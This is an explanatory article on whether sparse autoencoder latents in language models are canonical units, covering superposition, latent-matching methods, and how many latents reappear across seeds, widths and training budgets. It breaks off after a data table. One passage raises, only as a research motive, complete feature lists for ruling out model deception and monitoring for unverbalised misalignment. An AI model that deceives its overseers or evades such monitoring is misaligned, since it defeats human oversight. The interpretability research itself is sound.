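# Are sparse autoencoder latents canonical? Evidence from random seeds, dictionary width and meta-decomposition

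## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what would make it a canonical unit?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to express the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs mostly on language models. They call the entries of the list latents, and many latents are easy to describe. For example, one is active on Arabic script and another on strings of DNA letters. This suggests that the list might be an inventory of the concepts the larger network computes with. That can be true only if the list depends on the network and not on how the SAE was trained.

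### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. In the layers inside multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron. It is often hard to interpret a neuron by looking at what makes it fire, because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

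The usual explanation is superposition, in which the layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property such as "this text is in French". The features can't all have perpendicular directions, since a plane, for example, has room for only two. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rare, it stored the others too, along directions that overlap.

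*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example that shows why it matters that features are rare. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, a readout along its direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −0.5. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so recovery is exact. If all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as for no features. Storing three features in two dimensions therefore causes little error as long as they seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues also point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though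 the directions do not overlap.

In 2026 several researchers argued that neurons deserve a better reputation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as SAEs. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire presented as a working hypothesis, attributed the well-known tangles in Inception v1 to architectural problems and weak tools. Later architectural improvements made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and data. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part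 1*, studied what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it fire, and found that it added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

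None of this shows that neurons fire on only one thing, so the original observation stands, though superposition is now a contested explanation of it. The dispute matters for SAEs. Neurons are part of the network and are the same for everyone who studies the model, while a latent comes from a second training run and depends on the choices made for that run.

### The autoencoder

An SAE of width $m$ has $m$ latents, and $m$ is usually much larger than the number $n$ of entries in the activation $x$. It works in two steps. The encoder turns the activation into $m$ latent activations, most of them zero, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation of $x$:

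$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

Each latent has one row of the matrix $W^{\text{enc}}$ and one column of $W^{\text{dec}}$. The row, together with an offset from $b^{\text{enc}}$ and the function $\sigma$, determines when the latent is active and how strongly. The column is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. If we write $d_i$ for the column of latent $i$, the second equation becomes $\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$, a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions. Researchers often call the set of directions the dictionary.

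Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in a form that covers the common variants:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Some variants need the third, which reactivates latents that have stopped firing.

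The sparsity term is needed because, with more latents than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write $x$ as a weighted sum, and reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between them. If superposition is right and only a few features are present on any one token, it makes sense to look for a sparse way of writing $x$. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and on average only 35 to 44 latents were active on a token.

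The three best-known variants make activations sparse in different ways. A ReLU SAE uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and penalises the sum of the latent activations (an L1 penalty). This pushes weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks strong ones, which harms the reconstruction. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets activations below it to zero, and directly penalises the number of active latents (L0).

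This loss does not measure how the larger network uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE could in theory learn structure in the text that the network does not use in its computation, so they checked the downstream effects of their latents separately. Deleting the contribution of their Arabic-script latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98 percent of those where its activation exceeds 5. The neuron whose activity tracked the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so examining neurons alone would not have revealed the latent.

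However, the same latent does not fire on several occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", the definite article, where a different Arabic latent fires instead. A latent's label can thus be accurate even if the latent reflects only one of several ways to divide the same concept among latents.

### One activation, two latents

As a toy example, suppose the activation is $x = (5, 4)$ and the autoencoder has three latents, ReLU and zero offsets.

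| Latent | Encoder row | Row times $x$ | After ReLU | Decoder direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.75) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1.25) | 5 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 4) |
| C | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.6 | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (5, 4), so two active latents rebuild the activation exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2 + 5 = 7.

Other dictionaries also reconstruct this activation perfectly. One with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs latent activations of 5 and 4, for a sparsity penalty of 9. Another might contain a single latent pointing along the activation, roughly (0.78, 0.62), which needs one latent activation of about 6.4. The penalty is lowest for the last dictionary, where one latent represents what the first dictionary splits between A and B. No dictionary with directions of length one can reconstruct the activation perfectly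 with a lower penalty, because 6.4 is the length of the activation.

Limited width stops an SAE from giving every activation its own latent. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations with at most 131,072 latents, so each direction had to be reused across many inputs. The argument that latents are the network's own concepts depends on this reuse singling out one set of directions. Widening the dictionary relaxes the constraint and strengthens the tendency to absorb several things into one latent.

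### Latents, features and canonical units

Bricken and colleagues used "feature" both for what the network represents and for what the SAE learned. Later authors distinguish the two. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses "latent" for a row of the encoder with its matching decoder direction, and "feature" for the concept that the latent may represent.

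On the strong reading, latents form what Leask and colleagues call a canonical set of units, one that is unique, complete and atomic. Unique means that there is only one such set. The direct test of uniqueness is to train a second SAE on the same activations with a different seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. If the second dictionary contains different latents, at least one of the two is not the unique set, and the training procedure gives researchers no way to tell which.

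A dictionary is complete if it is missing no features. If a wider dictionary has latents that carry information a narrower one lacks, the narrower one is incomplete. This comparison can't prove that a dictionary is complete, because an even wider one might reveal features it lacks.

An atomic unit cannot be broken down into smaller ones, so we can test whether a latent is atomic by trying to decompose it. Leask and colleagues illustrate how latents can fail to be atomic with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can learn one for each colour and each shape, and represents a blue square with two of them. An SAE with nine latents can learn one for every combination, and represents a blue square with a single "blue square" latent. The wider SAE is sparser and all its latents are easy to interpret, but none is atomic because each combines a colour and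 a shape.

Evidence against one of these properties does not settle whether the others hold. In principle, training with any seed could produce the same nine combinations of colour and shape, so the dictionary would be reproducible but not atomic.

### The hope of a complete list

When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionaries from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384 latents, one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, became three and then many more. They named this feature splitting. They conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if its width were unlimited, and called the members of that set "true features". On this view, a narrow dictionary is a less specific summary of roughly the same features, so choosing the correct width matters less than it seems to.

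Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether features exist in the network or are a convenient description after the fact, but they leaned towards existence. Their main reason came from a second transformer, trained on the same data from a different seed and given its own SAE. The Arabic latent's activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of its counterpart in the second SAE. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the two models' neurons. This is real agreement between separately trained networks, but half the latents had a best match weaker than 0.72.

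The question matters for safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and thought that listing every feature could help. A full list would supply what they called a "universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation", allowing claims that begin with "no feature in this model". They expected the list to include features for deceptive behaviour, since a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. The claim they had in mind was that none of these features takes part in certain circuits, the chains of features that produce particular outputs. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) aimed for claims like "a model will never lie" and suggested that a complete set of features might give one something to enumerate over, but called the idea vague and highly speculative.

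Such an argument requires more from a dictionary than interpretable latents. An incomplete dictionary cannot support a claim about every feature. If the latents change with the random seed, an audit of one dictionary may miss a latent that another would have contained. An auditor can also miss a feature that appears only within a compound latent, such as "blue" when the dictionary contains only "blue square".

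Anthropic, the AI company where Elhage, Bricken and Olah did this work, has since changed its interpretability priorities. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported on December 3 that the team had historically focused on understanding models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment they do not put into words. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency and do not settle whether a complete list of features exists.

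### When two dictionaries are the same

An SAE's latents have no inherent order, so two SAEs can list the same latents differently and still be the same dictionary. In the toy example, swapping both the encoder rows and the decoder directions of A and B doesn't change the SAE's output for any input. Three latents have 6 possible orders. For 32,768 latents, a common width, the number of orders has more than 130,000 digits, so two training runs that found identical latents would almost certainly list them in different orders.

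A ReLU SAE's latents can also be rescaled without changing its output. If we double latent B's encoder row, so that its activation is 10, and halve its decoder direction to (0.3, 0.4), its contribution is still (3, 4). Without a constraint, this freedom would undermine the L1 penalty. Shrinking the activation to 0.5 and stretching the direction to (6, 8) would cut the penalty on B to a tenth without making the SAE any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length one, and later training recipes kept that constraint. Under TopK, rescaling a single latent can change which $k$ activations are the largest, and so which latents are active.

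Reordering or rescaling the latents doesn't count against uniqueness. The directions need to be identifiable, meaning that the data determine them up to those two changes. Shi and colleagues distinguish identifiability from being able to read feature values out of an activation, which can be possible even when more than one dictionary fits the data. Paulo and Belrose allow for reordering when they compare seeds. If one SAE is just a shuffled copy of another, a sound method must conclude that the two contain the same features, so it must first match each latent in one to its counterpart in the other.

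## How do researchers decide that two dictionaries contain the same latent?

Most comparisons start from the decoder directions. If two SAEs read the same layer of the same network, their directions are vectors in the same space, and we can measure how nearly they point the same way with the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on length, so rescaling a latent doesn't change it. In the toy example above, latents A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.6.

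The same formula works for encoder rows. Many training recipes start the decoder as a copy of the encoder, but the two can diverge during training, so encoder and decoder cosines can differ.

### From a table of cosines to matched latents

Suppose two dictionaries have three latents each, with these decoder cosines:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| a2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
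| a3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

We count two latents as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the latent in the second that has the highest cosine with it. Here a1 matches b1 (0.95), a2 also matches b1 (0.75), and a3 matches b3 (0.40), so two of the three latents count as shared. The rule is many-to-one, since both a1 and a2 can match b1.

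The answer can change if we start from the other dictionary. The nearest neighbours of b1, b2 and b3 are a1, a2 and a3, with cosines of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, so only one of the three is shared. The average of these highest cosines, called the mean maximum cosine similarity, also changes, from 0.70 to 0.65. *Group-SAE* (2024) uses this average to compare SAEs trained in different ways and notes that its interpretation depends on the direction of the comparison.

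One-to-one matching uses each latent only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total cosine. Of the six possible pairings, the best is a1 with b1, a2 with b2 and a3 with b3, for a total of 1.95 and a mean of 0.65. Pairing a2 with b1 would raise a2's cosine from 0.60 to 0.75 but leave a1 with at most 0.20. Only a1 passes the threshold, so one of the three latents counts as shared.

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing of latents without listing every possible pairing, which would be infeasible with thousands of latents. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

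Song and colleagues propose the mean cosine over this best pairing as a standard measure of agreement between runs. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $n$ latents it is

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. In the example it is 0.65. With more than two runs, they average it over all pairs of runs. Taking the best pairing removes the effect of order, and dividing by the lengths removes the effect of scale. The absolute value also makes opposite directions count as identical. This is standard in dictionary learning, where coefficients can be negative, but it is questionable for SAEs. Their activations are usually never negative, so two latents with opposite directions always push the reconstruction in opposite ways.

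In practice the two matching rules differ less than in the example, at least for dictionaries of equal width. Paulo and Belrose use one-to-one matching, but found essentially the same share of shared latents when they used nearest neighbours instead. Like a2, the latents that did better under the nearest-neighbour rule had a nearest neighbour that already had a partner. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use nearest neighbours because finding them takes much less computation. They compared this rule with the Hungarian algorithm and found that about 98 percent of the latents matched under either rule were matched under both.

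The choice of matching method matters more when the dictionaries differ in width. If a broad latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to three specific latents in a wider one, one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of them.

### Where the 0.7 threshold comes from

Every latent has a nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, however distant, so counting matches requires a cut-off. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because random directions there are almost perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) notes that the average absolute cosine between random directions in 512 dimensions is about 0.035.

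Leask and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold while comparing dictionaries of different widths. They added latents from a wider GPT-2 SAE to a narrower one, one at a time. Latents whose highest cosine similarity with the narrower dictionary was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, and those above 0.7 tended to worsen it, presumably because they repeated what was already there. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. Later work on seeds adopted the 0.7 threshold, which was an empirical choice for one set of SAEs.

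A better reason for a cut-off in this region is that the matched cosines in Paulo and Belrose's data form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of poor matches. If few latents lie between the clusters, the exact cut-off matters little. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the cut-off and found that with a higher one, fewer latents always count as reappearing, but the ranking of SAE variants by stability stays the same.

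A fixed threshold works less well when all the cosines are lower. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with $k$ set to 64, 128 and 256. To check whether 0.7 was too strict at $k = 256$, they set a separate threshold for each $k$, high enough to exclude 95 percent of the best matches that arise by chance. This raised the share of matched latents at $k = 256$ from at most 4.4 percent to between 12.6 and 15 percent. The fixed threshold had missed some real matches, but SAEs with $k = 256$ still agreed far less than the others.

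### Requiring the encoder to agree

Paulo and Belrose also compare encoders. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows, and count a latent as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In the example, a1 would no longer count if the encoder matching paired it with b2, or if its encoder cosine with b1 were only 0.6.

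Both parts of the rule are needed, because two matchings can agree on a partner that is not very similar. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared an SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 66.6 percent of latents, far more often than expected by chance with at least 16,000 candidates. Yet the mean decoder cosine was only 0.454, and 2.2 percent of latents met the full rule. In another comparison, the two matchings agreed on a pair with a mean cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, but the automatic description of one latent mentioned medical topics and its partner's mentioned mathematical expressions and code.

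### Counting over many seeds

Comparing two SAEs gives each latent a yes or a no. Gerasimov and colleagues turn this into a rate. They choose one SAE as the anchor, train $N$ others from different seeds, and compute for each anchor latent $a_i$ the reappearance rate

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(a_i, b_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

The bracket is 1 if SAE number $k$ contains a counterpart and 0 if it doesn't. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In their main experiment $N$ is 95, so a stable latent has counterparts in at least 91 of the other SAEs and an unstable one in at most 4.

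Other researchers call latents "stable" based on far fewer runs. Lim and colleagues mostly train three SAEs and call a latent stable if it has a match in both of the other SAEs. A latent that reappears in 70 percent of runs would pass that test about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), but it would be neither stable nor unstable by the stricter definition.

### What a match shows

Two latents might have a high cosine by chance, because latents are not spread evenly over all directions and one in a crowded region is more likely to land near something in the other dictionary. Lim and colleagues tested this by applying a single random rotation to the whole second dictionary. The rotation preserves the cosines within that dictionary, and so its crowding, but destroys any correspondence with the first. After rotation, no latent had a match above 0.7. Crowding alone therefore doesn't produce matches,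 and those between the unrotated dictionaries reflect something that both training runs learned from the activations.

Cosine matching could still pick the wrong latent if several in the partner dictionary point in similar directions. To check this, Lim and colleagues computed the correlation between each stable latent's activations and those of its best match over 1.31 million tokens. The median correlation was 0.90 for $k$ of 64 and 128. It was at most 0.03 for both the second-best match and the nearest neighbour within the latent's own dictionary. The correlation with the best match was highest in the most crowded regions, where confusion should be most likely. This is good evidence that cosine matching finds the right partner, at least among stable latents in these SAEs.

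However, Lim and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same activations in the same order, which they think makes the dictionaries easier to match. They also note that firing on the same tokens doesn't show that two latents play the same causal role in the model.

As a different control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. Automatically generated descriptions of latents from these SAEs could still score well, so checking whether latents reappear across dictionaries revealed a problem that the description scores did not.

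For a trained model, matched latents with high cosine similarity tend to have similar descriptions. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines from 0.34 to 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. These ratings cannot justify a cut-off at exactly 0.7, because the upper group includes pairs on both sides of it.

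### What decoder cosine leaves out

Decoder cosine ignores the activations, on which a latent's contribution also depends. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, gives a formula for the rest. Take the squared difference between two latents' contributions, add it up over all tokens, and divide by the squared size of the first latent's contributions. For directions of length one, the result is

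$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. If the second latent never fired, the result would be 1. Some other values:

| Decoder cosine $c$ | Agreement in firing $\rho$ | Relative strength $r$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
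| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

In the second row the directions are identical, but the latents' activations agree so poorly that the match is no better than one with a latent that never fires. The last row shows that a match at the threshold is weak, because the difference is 60 percent of the original even if both latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength.

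Li built an extreme case by copying an SAE, keeping its decoder directions and shuffling the encoder rows among the latents. Every latent had a decoder cosine of 1 with its copy, but none of the 640 sampled pairs had nearly the same effect when Li removed them from the network. Paulo and Belrose's rule would reject these pairs because matching the encoders would give different partners than matching the decoders. But encoder cosine can't fully replace comparing activations, because whether a latent fires also depends on its offset and, in a TopK SAE, on how strongly the other latents respond.

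Leask and colleagues chose decoder cosine over comparing activations because it takes less compute and captures a latent's effect on the reconstruction. On two of their GPT-2 SAEs the measures largely agreed, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. Decoder cosine is therefore a reasonable first filter, but it is not a test of whether two latents do the same thing.

### Why a percentage and a mean are not comparable

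Researchers summarise agreement as either the percentage of latents that are shared or the mean cosine, and the two measures can rank the same results differently. If three pairs of latents each have a cosine of 0.69, the mean is 0.69, but none counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If the cosines are 1, 1 and 0, the mean is lower, at 0.67, but two of the three pairs count as shared.

This happens with real SAEs too. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and scored the agreement between seeds in three ways:

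| Training recipe | Mean highest cosine | Highest cosine above 0.7 | Shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder starts as a copy of the encoder | 0.48 | 48% | 1.7% |
| Separate starting weights, with a penalty on large weights | 0.51 | 7% | 4.9% |

The means are nearly equal, but which recipe appears more reproducible depends on which of the other two columns one uses. The percentage also depends on which latents one counts. With both the copied start and the weight penalty, 12.5 percent of all latents were shared, compared with 22.5 percent of those that had not collapsed during training.

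Chance also affects the two kinds of score differently. In Lim and colleagues' rotation check, chance produced no matches at 0.7, so the percentage shared would be zero. A mean maximum cosine is well above zero even for random dictionaries, because it averages each latent's highest cosine among thousands of comparisons. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, calculated this baseline from the geometry of random vectors. For a small network with 128-dimensional activations, a score of 0.73 was 2.44 times the baseline, so the baseline was about 0.30. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every decoder score against such a baseline and checking that the latents fire on the same held-out data.

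Some work avoids the problem by reporting several summaries of the same matching. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, gives the mean and median cosine along with the fractions above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. When papers report only one summary, their results can seem to conflict. For example, Paulo and Belrose report that 30 percent of latents are shared, while Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80. These figures come from different models, and the 30 percent is the share of latents that pass two thresholds, while PW-MCC is an average over all latents, including those with no good counterpart.

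## How many latents reappear when only the random seed changes?

In most published tests of TopK SAEs, between 30 and 70 percent of the latents have a close counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different seed. The spread comes from how each group counts matches and from differences in the base model (the network whose activations the SAE reads), the number of active latents, the width and the amount of training data. Two groups find that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty agree best across seeds, while a third finds that TopK SAEs do.

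### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose (January 2025, revised for ICLR 2026) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of the sixth MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. Under their strict matching rule, 42 percent of the latents had a counterpart in the other SAE.

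They then trained seven more SAEs and measured the share of latents that had no counterpart in any of the others. This share was 58 percent with two SAEs and still about 35 percent with nine.

This decline is much slower than it would be if all latents were equally likely to reappear. If each had a 42 percent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight other SAEs ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). The latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear, and a large group almost never does. Paulo and Belrose found that the share of latents unique to one SAE fits a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. Nine seeds are few for such an extrapolation, but training a handful of extra SAEs clearly doesn't produce a match for every latent.

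The lowest headline figure, 30 percent of latents with a counterpart, comes from SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, the largest model tested. The model and the dictionary both grew, so this comparison alone doesn't show which lowered the share.

Paulo and Belrose also point out that training SAEs from the same seed can make their latents more similar. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used one seed for every SAE. Other researchers had matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared starting weights.

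### Ninety-six seeds

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs, enough to estimate a separate reappearance rate for each latent. Each SAE had 16,384 latents with $k = 64$ and read GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, again in the same order for every seed.

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few latents were close to the average. By the cut-offs given earlier, about 52 percent were stable and about 10 percent were unstable. To give an overall average of 0.75, the remaining 38 percent must have reappeared in about 60 percent of runs on average. This fits Paulo and Belrose's results from nine seeds, which a fixed 42 percent chance of reappearing for every latent could not explain.

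The unstable group is much smaller here than the 35 percent of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of nine SAEs. At least three differences between the experiments could matter. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, use dictionaries half as wide, and read the residual stream rather than the output of an MLP block. A difference of a few points between experiments means little. In a separate survey of models and layers, Gerasimov and colleagues report 8 percent unstable and 45 percent stable latents for the same GPT-2 layer and width.

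They also trained other kinds of SAE on this layer, all with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
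| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 84.1% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK limits the number of active latents over a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. It performs almost exactly like TopK. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. It is more stable than TopK but reconstructs less accurately.

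### More active latents, less agreement

In the table, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 improves TopK reconstruction but more than doubles the share of unstable latents. Paulo and Belrose also found that the overlap between seeds shrinks as $k$ grows.

Agreement can fall sharply at high $k$. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on layer 3 of Pythia 70M and measured the share of latents that had a counterpart in both of two other SAEs. After 1 billion tokens, the share was 64 percent for $k = 64$, 56 percent for $k = 128$ and 3.4 percent for $k = 256$. Activations in this model have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with $k = 256$ is barely sparse, since it uses half as many latents on each token as there are dimensions.

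Dead latents, which never fire, explain part of the drop. They made up 69 percent of the dictionary at $k = 256$, compared with 0.2 percent at $k = 64$ and 1.4 percent at $k = 128$. Among the latents that fired at $k = 256$, about 16 percent were stable, a quarter of the share at $k = 64$.

### Width, layer and base model

Paulo and Belrose found that a smaller share of latents reappears across seeds in wider dictionaries when everything else stays the same. The pattern was less uniform in Gerasimov and colleagues' survey, which tested three layers in each of three models, with dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents.

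In Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell at every layer as the dictionary widened from 16,384 to 65,536 latents, including from 68 to 51 percent at layer 18. At layer 4, however, it rose from 34 to 39 percent in GPT-2 and from 42 to 63 percent in Pythia 160M. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the unstable share rose from 10 to 47 percent when the width doubled from 32,768 to 65,536. A width comparison at one layer is therefore a poor predictor of the effect elsewhere.

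Depth also matters, but its effect again varies between models. In GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents, the share of unstable latents was 22 percent at layer 4, 8 percent at layer 7 and 3 percent at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers of Pythia 160M and lower overlap in the early layers and the last one. They found more agreement for SAEs trained on MLP outputs than on the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, but not in Pythia.

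Model size alone does not predict agreement well. With $k = 64$ and 16 latents per activation dimension, Lim and colleagues found that 64 percent of latents were stable in Pythia 70M and 67 percent in Pythia 160M after 1 billion tokens. After 500 million tokens, the shares were 56 percent for Pythia 410M and 57 percent for GPT-2 small. Their 67 percent for Pythia 160M is well above the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found for the same model. Lim and colleagues used a more lenient matching rule, a narrower dictionary and the residual stream, so the two results can differ even though the model is the same.

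### How far more training data helps

Agreement grows with training. Lim and colleagues considered only latents that fired often enough to measure and that matched in both of the other SAEs or in neither. Of these, 15 percent were stable after 50 million training tokens and 76 percent after 1 billion.

However, more data doesn't eliminate the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens while keeping the rest of their main TopK setup fixed. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8 percent. The stable share was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly.

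In October 2026 Ghosh and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs before it has the same latents as one trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule and found these shares of latents with a counterpart in the longer run:

| Base model | SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
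| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Pythia 160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |
| Pythia 160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |

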